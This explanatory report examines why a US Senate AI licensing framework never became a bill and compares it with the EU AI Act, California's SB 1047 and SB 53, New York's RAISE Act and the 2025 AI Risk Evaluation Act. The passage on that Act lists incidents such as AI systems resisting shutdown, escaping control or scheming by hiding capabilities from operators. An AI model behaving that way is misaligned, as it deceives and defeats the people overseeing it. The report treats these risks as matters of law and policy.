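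Saunders said that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have got around OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said the company's newest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, but that it would probably take longer.

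Saunders had also discovered, on leaving OpenAI, that departing staff would lose their shares in the company unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it. Toner explained that existing whistleblower laws might not help, because they generally protect people who report lawbreaking, and much of what worried AI employees was legal. She, Saunders and Mitchell all wanted better protection for whistleblowers, which the framework did not include.

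The witnesses supported the framework less uniformly than Blumenthal may have wished. Harris endorsed licensing, registration and liability. Saunders backed an independent oversight body and compulsory transparency. Toner listed six measures, including outside audits and clearer liability but not licensing, and told the senators that no single law could manage the technology. Mitchell mainly wanted federal research money and documentation requirements. She suggested that Congress require companies to show they had met goals such as privacy or fairness, without dictating how their engineers work.

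### The bills that senators did write

Senators on the same subcommittee wrote several other AI bills in these months. On the day of the September 2023 hearing, Klobuchar and Hawley introduced a bill with Coons and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, to ban deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, had another bill to require labels on political advertisements made with AI. Both bills got through the Rules Committee, which Klobuchar chaired, but she said in September 2024 that the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, was holding them up.

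The Judiciary Committee approved S. 1199, a bill on the sexual abuse of children online, in May 2023. The Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024) shows that Hawley asked the full Senate to pass it the following February. In July 2024 the Senate passed a bill of Durbin's that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, a small part of what the framework had proposed. Neither bill became law in that Congress.

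These bills faced the same Senate leaders and the same election as the framework, and technology companies could lobby against them too. But none of them had to define which AI models were dangerous enough to need a license, or create a regulator to issue one. This suggests that the licensing proposal was the obstacle, though the comparison is imperfect because narrow bills are also easier to write and provoke less opposition.

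Ranked by how well the evidence explains the missing text, the main explanations are:

| Explanation | Who offered it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing was hard to draft | Senators and witnesses, about AI laws generally | Good |
| Republicans distrusted a new regulator | Inferred from individual Republicans' remarks | Fairly good |
| The two authors had different priorities | Inferred from what they worked on | Moderate |
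| The 2024 election took up time | Inferred from the dates | Moderate, but only for 2024 |
| The Commerce Committee had a claim to the subject | Cruz, about the June 2023 bill | Weak |
| Majority Leader Chuck Schumer ran a separate process | Hawley, about AI bills generally | Weak |
| Companies lobbied against it | Hawley, as a prediction | Weak |
| President Biden's executive order eased the pressure | Inferred from the dates | Very weak |

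### Who would need a licence?

Ossoff returned to the problem of definition in September 2023, when he asked whether a law should cover the most powerful models at any given moment or every model above a fixed level. Smith replied that people in industry, government and universities were still trying to answer that question.

They had not settled it a year later. "What good is licensing going to do?" Kennedy asked the insiders. Harris compared it to law and medicine, in which people who break their profession's code can no longer practise. Kennedy asked what the code for AI would contain, and Harris said systems should not harm people, discriminate against them or give them harmful advice. Most people would agree with those rules, but a regulator could not enforce them without knowing how much harm, and how likely, should lead to a company losing its licence.

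Harris and Mitchell also differed in their approach to open-weight models. Harris wanted no exemptions for them in any AI law. Mitchell, who worked for Hugging Face, said that openness was a matter of degree and that a website could, for example, require people to complete training before downloading a risky model. Saunders suggested limiting a law's reach by testing models regularly and imposing extra requirements only on those that proved dangerous, though someone would still have to decide which models to test.

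Supporters outside Congress saw the same gap. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* praised the senators' approach but said that legislative text "must include specific criteria".

A bill was still possible despite these difficulties. In December 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four colleagues introduced a bill to set up an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models. Blumenthal and Hawley introduced their own bill in September 2025, for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). Senators also often introduce rough bills and improve them later, as Hawley and Blumenthal had arguably done with their Section 230 bill. The difficulty of drafting explains the missed deadline in 2023 well, but it is less convincing as the only reason the two senators went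 sixteen months without introducing the framework as a bill.

### Republican votes

Democrats and their independent allies held 51 Senate seats, so they needed at least nine Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Hawley was one, and Graham was a likely second because he had co-written a bill for a new technology regulator. Finding seven more would have been difficult. The Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) reported that Cruz had argued in December 2023 that heavy-handed regulation could stifle innovation. The bill he was objecting to did not create an agency. J.D. Vance of Ohio, days before he became Donald Trump's running mate, said AI regulation would entrench the big technology companies, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce tries to boost AI and privacy before August recess* (2024).

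Even Republicans on the subcommittee who wanted new technology laws had other priorities. Kennedy preferred a simple bill requiring companies to tell people when AI had produced something. Marsha Blackburn said in September 2024 that Congress needed a national privacy law "before we start down the AI path". Congress had failed for years to pass one.

However, Republicans were willing to vote for rules on technology companies. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for Blumenthal and Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act, though that act did not require anyone to get a licence. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, also planned a bill with the Democrat Maria Cantwell to license the release of advanced models, according to *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems*, a notice from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

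Senators can also introduce a bill that has no chance of passing, as Bennet and Welch did with theirs. Blumenthal and Hawley may have been less willing to do so because they were trying to build a bipartisan coalition. Senators can endorse a framework if they support licensing in principle, but to support a bill they must also accept a particular budget, threshold and set of powers. This ties the drafting problem to the political one, because each detail that made the text clearer could also have driven away a supporter. The narrower bills avoided both problems.

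### What each author worked on

Hawley spent his time on the part of the framework he liked best, the right to sue. After Cruz blocked the Section 230 bill, Hawley promoted it again the following month at a Homeland Security Committee hearing (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed, Defends Americans’ Right to Protect Themselves*, 2024). In April he told the Judiciary subcommittee that victims of sexual deepfakes should be able to go to court. His office's accounts of these events do not mention licensing.

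Blumenthal spoke about licensing and an oversight body more often, but he also had the Kids Online Safety Act to get through Congress. He told the insiders' hearing that finishing that work was urgent. With that bill close to passing, he had a good reason to put off a harder one, and this may have mattered as much as any disagreement with Hawley over agencies.

Neither Blumenthal nor Hawley said that they had fallen out over the text. Hawley told Blumenthal in September 2024 that working with him had been "a real pleasure", and licences had been among Hawley's own principles since June 2023. Their 2025 bill also gave a federal department a role in testing AI, so Hawley's distrust of regulators did not rule out every compromise. But if they disagreed in private about how much power to give an agency, outsiders could not have distinguished that from a drafting problem.

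### Seven weeks before an election

Blumenthal promised a text "very, very shortly" seven weeks before the November 2024 election, when Congress had few working days left. Committees were already struggling to find time for AI. In July, Axios reported that senators had recently cancelled many of the meetings where they were due to vote on AI bills. Republicans then won control of the Senate, so Blumenthal would soon lose his chairmanship. By then, any bill he introduced would lapse within weeks.

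The election probably explains why no text appeared in the last few months, although others could have introduced a bill then, as Romney did when he was about to retire. It does not explain why Blumenthal missed his first deadline, which fell more than ten months before the vote.

### The Commerce Committee

In June 2023 Hawley told Axios that any AI legislation would have to go through the Judiciary Committee and through his and Blumenthal's subcommittee. A week later, he and Blumenthal introduced the Section 230 bill, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the same day, as ProPublica's *S.1993* (2023) records.

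The Commerce Committee was also working on AI. It held its own hearing on 12 September 2023, at the same time as Blumenthal and Hawley's, according to IAPP's *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation*. Cantwell, who chaired the committee, had her own licensing plan with Young, and Cruz was its senior Republican. A bill to license AI companies might well have gone to Commerce too, where Blumenthal and Hawley would have had no control over it.

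Cruz objected that Commerce had not considered the Section 230 bill. The risk of losing a bill to another committee might have discouraged Blumenthal and Hawley from writing the framework as one, but it hadn't stopped them from writing the Section 230 bill in June 2023. They could also have avoided the problem by amending antitrust law, as Warren and Graham had in their bill.

### Schumer's forums

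Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader, decided which bills reached the Senate floor. He had formed his own AI group with Young, Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican. The day after the framework's hearing, he held the first of a series of closed "AI Insight Forums", where senators heard from speakers including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, and union and civil society leaders.

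Hawley disliked the exercise. He told Kang he was disappointed that it wasn't "a real hearing". As he left the first forum, he called it "a lot of song and dance" to hide a lack of progress, according to NTD's *Senate’s Star-Studded AI Forum Produces Little Progress for Regulation*. By April 2024 he was blaming Senate leaders for not bringing AI bills to a vote. Blumenthal, by contrast, thanked Schumer for his support and said their efforts complemented each other.

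The forums ended in December 2023, when Rounds said the group had "five or six" bills in mind and expected committees to work on them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). In January 2024, Schumer called AI legislation one of the Senate's top priorities for the year, as the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows. In May, he and his three partners published a roadmap that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, left most lawmaking to the committees, and did not call for licences or a new regulator.

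Schumer therefore gave the framework no help, and his forums took up much of the attention senators gave to AI. But he didn't prevent anyone from writing a bill, and he even gave Blumenthal an opening by sending the work back to committees. Hawley complained about getting floor votes, but the framework never got far enough to need one.

### Lobbying

Hawley predicted in June 2023 that rich and influential companies would "begin to circle the wagons". Axios noted then that aggressive lobbying had already helped defeat similar rules for social media. OpenAI reported spending about $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, but it also lobbied on many other subjects. Companies do not have to report how much they spend lobbying on each bill or proposal.

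The clearest evidence concerns the Section 230 bill. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) reports that TechFreedom, a technology policy group, organised the December 2023 letter against the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, signed the letter, and its chief executive called the bill "slapdash" in *Sen. Hawley fast tracks bill to strip generative AI of Section 230*, contrasting it with the "real progress" of Schumer's forums. The American Civil Liberties Union also signed the letter, so the opposition was not limited to industry.

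Harris, who had helped write AI bills in California, told the insiders' hearing that lobbyists would ask at the last minute to replace "shall" with "may", which would make a requirement optional. He suspected that some of them had not spoken to their own chief executives, who kept asking for regulation in public. But he was describing California's legislature, where lobbyists had bill text to weaken. No similar account has emerged about the framework, which Microsoft had publicly supported. Companies may have discouraged senators in private meetings, but there is no record of it.

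### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, seven weeks after the framework came out. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government when they trained models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share their safety test results. These requirements were close to the registration that Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, so some senators may have felt less need to hurry.

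None of those involved seems to have cited the executive order as the reason, and Schumer was still calling for legislation in January. The order could not create a licensing system or let victims sue. It may even have made Blumenthal and Hawley's task easier, since they could have copied its threshold into a bill.

The government's testing work probably did more to reassure people. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, examine their models before and after release. When Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked about these agreements at the insiders' hearing, Toner and Mitchell welcomed them. Blumenthal still told the hearing that there was "no time to lose". President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, seventeen days after the 118th Congress ended.

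## How does the framework compare with the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047?

Blumenthal and Hawley's main proposal was to require a licence to develop general-purpose AI models, which neither the European Union nor California does. The EU's AI Act requires checks before companies sell AI for certain risky uses, but a company can release a model like GPT-4 without anyone's approval. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but each developer would have made the initial judgement about its own model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025.

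| | Framework | EU AI Act | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers coverage | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models, and models for high-risk uses | High-risk uses, and all general-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $100 million of computing power | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million |
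| Permission before release | Yes, a licence | Only for some high-risk uses | No, but a ban on release at "unreasonable risk" | No |
| Who checks | Independent oversight body | The company or an outside body for high-risk uses, the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models | Private auditors and the attorney general | The company, which reports to the state |
| Liability | Victims and the oversight body could sue | Separate product liability law | Attorney general could seek damages | No new right for victims |
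| Largest penalties | Not specified | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for most breaches, 7% or €35 million for banned practices | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Less paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk | Same rules, with tests that consider modified copies | Same rules |
| Status in December 2026 | Never a bill | Partly in force | Vetoed | In force |

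### Europe's two tracks

Montgomery told the senators in May 2023 that Europe's planned law regulated uses of AI, the approach IBM wanted. The AI Act that the EU adopted in June 2024 also included separate rules for general-purpose models. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's text with the latest changes marked.

The rules for high-risk uses cover AI in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They also cover AI in some products that already need outside approval, including certain medical devices. A company selling such a system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records and make sure that people can oversee it. Before the sale, someone has to confirm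 through a "conformity assessment" that the system meets these requirements. The company then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles sold in Europe.

For most of the listed uses, the company does this assessment itself, but makers of facial recognition and other biometric systems must use an outside organisation, called a notified body, unless they have fully applied official technical standards. Products that already needed outside approval still need it, and the AI becomes part of that review.

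The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider has to document its model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Providers of models with systemic risk also have to test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

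The EU AI Act's compute threshold is only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is less dangerous than its size suggests, and the European Commission can add a smaller model to the list based on its capabilities. This deals fairly well with Altman's concern that compute is only a rough guide to capability. The threshold also covers GPT-4, the framework's own example. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it, twice the European threshold but only a fifth of the one in SB 1047 and SB 53.

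### What the omnibus delayed

The EU amended the Act through the "digital omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

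The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the omnibus did not delay the bans already in force or the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The Commission's power to fine providers of these models began in August 2026, as did most of the transparency rules, under which people must be told when they are dealing with AI.

Some of the changes made the Act stricter. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse. In 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley had asked Congress for direct bans on both. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the omnibus gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

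The delay applies to the part of the Act that most resembles a licence, the pre-sale checks on high-risk uses. In December 2026, those checks are still a year or more away, while a company in Europe has to follow the rules for general-purpose models, which don't require approval.

### Is a European check a licence?

Some of those checks will work like licences once they apply. If a notified body refuses to certify a facial recognition system that needs its approval, the company can't legally sell the system in the EU. The body can also suspend or withdraw a certificate. Notified bodies are often private companies, but they act under a government's authority, and a developer waiting for a certificate would notice little difference from waiting for a government licence.

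Self-assessment is much weaker than licensing. The company faces penalties if it gets the assessment wrong, and a regulator can order the product off the market, but nobody outside the company has to approve the product before the first sale. Regulators therefore need to find the faulty products themselves. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an oversight body to deal with developers before problems arose, which self-assessment doesn't provide.

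The EU AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child. Even then, police generally need approval from a court or an independent authority. This is stricter than anything in the framework, but the approval covers only how police use the software, not who may develop it.

The EU AI Act doesn't require providers of general-purpose models to get approval before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations of training compute, or of learning that it will, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. It could therefore release the "GPT-12" that Smith compared to a new Boeing while regulators were still reviewing the notification. The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, have it restricted or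 recalled, which is closer to Russell's proposal for taking dangerous systems off the market than to Altman's licence.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered a model only if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices, as estimated by the developer. A company that modified someone else's covered model would become responsible as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and spent more than $10 million.

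SB 1047 concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. The bill did not cover a chatbot that defamed someone or wrongly rejected a loan applicant, although Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to cover both.

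Before training began, a developer would have needed:

- A written safety and security protocol, explaining how it would test the model and what would make it shut the model down.
- Cybersecurity to keep thieves from stealing or tampering with the model.
- The ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy it controlled.

The last four words of that list matter for open-weight models because Meta, for instance, would not have had to switch off copies on other people's computers. It would still have had to test what might happen if outsiders modified a model, including by removing its safeguards. A developer that could not keep that risk to a reasonable level could not have released the model.

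SB 1047 would have required developers to test, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Its strictest rule barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, but they would not have needed a licence. They would have had up to 30 days after release to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance, so the state might not have learned of a problem until the public already had the model.

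From 2026, the bill would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The bill included a modest version of Smith's plan for data centres, under which operators would check the identity of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. A data centre at the bill's minimum size could in theory train such a model in under twelve days.

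Under SB 1047, the attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation and award damages. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for later violations. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve regulations on audits and on updating the compute thresholds, but it could not approve or reject a model. Its members could not own shares in the companies it regulated, which is more concrete than the framework's call for strong conflict of interest rules.

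### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed on 29 September that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the argument that the state should leave the subject to the federal government. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

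Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model. It would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Montgomery had made much the same argument to the Senate. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, and said the rules had to keep pace with the technology.

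In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener replied that the governor's criticisms contradicted each other, summarising them as the claim that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He complained that Newsom's office had not raised them while there was still time to amend the bill. Wiener said the veto left developers with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, because the companies' voluntary promises were unenforceable and Congress was paralysed. His office also pointed to the support of Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most frequently cited researchers in AI.

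Newsom's criticisms were more consistent than Wiener acknowledged, because a law can miss dangerous small models and still burden harmless uses of large ones. But a bill about biological weapons has good reason not to depend on where people use a model, since someone making a weapon would not report a high-risk use. Newsom's point about small models was stronger, though it was a reason to expand the bill. SB 1047 let a state agency update the compute thresholds every year, but the $100 million minimum training cost was fixed except for inflation. As computing became cheaper, the cost of training a model of the same size could have fallen below that minimum.

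### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but drops its $100 million test (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they also have to publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

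SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, drops the earlier bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, its data centre rules and its Board of Frontier Models. It also omits the "kill switch" and compulsory outside audits, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes. Lawmakers weakened SB 53 further as it moved through the legislature. A California State Assembly analysis lists late changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. It also records that Anthropic supported the bill.

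Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months. This could give officials some warning about a powerful model that the public has never seen. The summaries are confidential, though, and the law gives officials no power to stop the company from using the model.

Most of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold and takes no more account of how people use a model. The legislature acknowledged in the text that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and need another law. Newsom could point to the report of an expert group he had set up in the meantime, but the bigger difference is probably the burden on companies. A badly placed threshold does less damage when the companies above it only have to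 publish their plans and follow them.

The weakness of this approach is that the company writes its own plan. SB 53 specifies which subjects the plan must cover, such as how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, but leaves the decisions to the developer. A company can also change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers also have some duties, including incident reporting, but the clause on fines mentions only large developers.

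New York's legislature originally passed a bill closer to SB 1047. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), it would have applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, complaining that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The technology industry had pressed for changes, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

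New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53, including its threshold, revenue test and published safety framework, but is stricter in places. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines rise to $3 million after a first violation. Both states require faster warnings when someone's life is in immediate danger.

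New York's law also contains the provision that comes closest to a licence. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. This is a registration requirement, since the statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the law doesn't let the regulator refuse one because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). That would total $365,000 over a whole year.

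New York's RAISE Act creates a specialised office inside the Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a kill switch, which would restore part of what California gave up. The office opened registration in November, and the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027. A draft federal bill could override all three states' laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI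 Act*.

### One developer under four sets of rules

Suppose a company spends $200 million training a general-purpose model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The company earns $2 billion a year and wants to sell the model in California and Europe. Before release, the company's own tests show that the model can give a novice useful help with making a pathogen.

Under the framework, a company would register and apply for a licence. If Congress gave it the power by statute, a regulator could then refuse the licence before the company released the model to the public.

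The company's model is 20 times over the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The company would probably have known this when it planned the training, so it would have had to notify the Commission early. It must assess and reduce the pathogen risk, but it can release the model without the Commission's approval. The Commission could fine it up to 3% of its turnover ($60 million) for breaking the rules, and restrict or recall the model.

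SB 1047 would have required a safety protocol and a shutdown capability before training. After the pathogen result, the company would have had to decide whether its safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level. If it released the model anyway, the attorney general could have sued, arguing that the company had judged wrongly. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have cost the company $20 million, and a later one $60 million, plus any damages.

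Under SB 53, the company has to follow its published framework and summarise the risk assessment when it releases the model. The law allows any release that the framework allows. If the company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.5% of what it spent on training. The money alone would hardly deter the company, but a penalty might still matter if it is worried about its reputation.

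If the company in the example had trained the same model for $90 million, SB 1047 would not have applied, but its obligations under the EU's rules and SB 53 would be the same. If it earned $400 million a year, SB 53 would no longer require a safety framework. Publishing the model's weights would barely change its paperwork under SB 53 or the EU's rules, but under SB 1047 the company would have had to consider how easily others could remove the safeguards.

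If someone used an AI model to make people ill, the victims' rights would depend on where they lived. The framework would have given them a federal right to sue the company that made the model. SB 1047 would have let only the attorney general bring its new claims. SB 53 gives victims no new claim, although they could still try suing for negligence under California law. In the EU, a revised directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness, but it covers only products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Victims would still have to show that the model was defective, and the company might reply that it worked as intended and a criminal misused it.

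## What bills did Blumenthal and Hawley introduce afterwards?

Blumenthal and Hawley jointly introduced three AI bills in 2025, after Republicans took control of the Senate. One would let people sue companies that trained AI on their data without consent. Another would make developers submit their most powerful models to government testing. The third, the GUARD Act, would restrict chatbots for children and is the only one a committee has approved. None of the three would create a licence. Hawley also worked on two liability bills with other Democrats.

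### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The testing bill, S. 2938, which the two senators introduced on 29 September 2025, comes closest to the framework's main idea. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Choosing the Energy Department makes some sense because it runs nuclear weapons laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and its staff are used to keeping secrets.

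S. 2938 covers any AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations. It counts both so that a developer could not avoid the bill by switching number formats. The bill would not cover GPT-4, the framework's own example, because training it took an estimated fifth of that number of operations.

The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution normally needs a vote in both chambers and the president's signature, so it is about as hard to enact as a new law. The rule would stop the department from widening its own powers, and Hawley may have liked it for that reason. But it would also make the threshold hard to update, and Altman had told Ossoff that updates would be necessary.

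A covered developer is any person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use. The framework had mentioned only companies. The definition includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run, so the duties would begin early. They could also reach people who have never trained a large model. A university team that substantially modified an open-weight model above the threshold for commercial use would become a covered developer, because the bill has no exemption for small organisations. Deploying a system includes releasing it as open source, which fills a gap in the framework.

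Every covered developer would have to take part in the programme and give the Secretary any materials needed to run it. These could include the code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Despite Amodei's warning about theft, the bill sets no security rules for the government's copies.

Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting these duties. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. Over 60 days, the fine would reach at least $60 million, which is the most the EU could fine a company with $2 billion in annual revenue for breaking its rules on general-purpose models. The bill does not specify who would bring a case against violators.

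The programme would offer classified tests of how likely a system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". Testers would have to attack a model's safeguards at least as skilfully as criminals or foreign governments might, and outside experts would make their own assessments where feasible. Each participant would get a formal report on the risks. The bill defines an adverse incident as one that involves any of these:

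- Loss of control, such as a system that breaks its operators' rules, pursues goals they did not intend or resists being shut down.
- A risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another enemy of the government will turn the system into a weapon.
- A threat to critical infrastructure.
- "A significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".
- Scheming, in which a system deceives the people who design or run it, for example by hiding what it can do.
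- An attempt at any of the above.

Weapons and loss of control dominated the July 2023 hearing, but the framework left both out. S. 2938 covers both, though its definition of loss of control is very loose. It includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which could describe a chatbot that writes three paragraphs when asked for one. That would be a serious flaw in a law that punished incidents, but it matters less here because the programme would only estimate how likely incidents were and would not require developers to report them.

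Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", and suggest any new office, agency or funding needed to run them. It would also outline ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing, an idea close to Smith's plan for licensed data centres. If the programme took its full 90 days to open, the first plan would draw on at most nine months of testing.

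The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing "artificial superintelligence", including "potential nationalization". The framework proposed nothing so drastic. The bill's definition covers AI that can work alone for long stretches, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. Altman had called matching people at most tasks artificial general intelligence, so the definition requires less than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

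The whole programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### How near is this to a licence?

S. 2938 contains no safety criteria that advanced models must meet before deployment, although Nextgov described it in 2025 as a ban on deploying them until they met set criteria. A developer must participate and hand over what the Secretary asks for, and can then release the model regardless of the test results. If the government's testers found that a model could give a novice useful help with making a pathogen, they would report this and recommend ways to contain the danger, but the bill would give them no power to stop the release.

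The department might have more control than this suggests, because the bill does not define participation. The Secretary could insist that a developer has not participated until testing is complete, and the bill sets no deadline for completing it. A company could challenge this in court, where, since *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide what "participate" means. But few companies would release a model while the case was pending if losing would cost them at least $1 million a day.

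*Review* (2025), on the security legislation blog Chemical Facility Security News, found that the bill would not let the department regulate developers directly. But it called the bill's combination of required reporting and fines "a de facto regulatory scheme" and said it was certain to become active regulation. That seems about right, although Congress would have to pass another law before the department could refuse anyone permission.

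S. 2938 is stricter than registration because a company that refused to cooperate could not release its model, but it is weaker than licensing because the department could not reject a company that did cooperate.

There is a good argument for gathering evidence first, as S. 2938 would, and leaving the choice of permanent rules to a later Congress. Guha and colleagues, CSET, and Anderljung and colleagues had all pointed out that a licensing agency would need standards that did not yet exist. But if a company developed a dangerous model in the meantime, the government might know exactly what was wrong with it and still be unable to stop its release.

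The bill's ban on deployment has no separate starting date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, up to three months before developers had a programme to join. The bill also provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News noted, despite Blumenthal's repeated calls to give a regulator enough resources.

The Energy Department is also not the independent body that the framework called for, since its Secretary sits in the Cabinet and serves at the president's pleasure. That looked like a bigger concession in 2025, before the decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Under that decision, the president could probably remove the members of a new licensing commission at will too.

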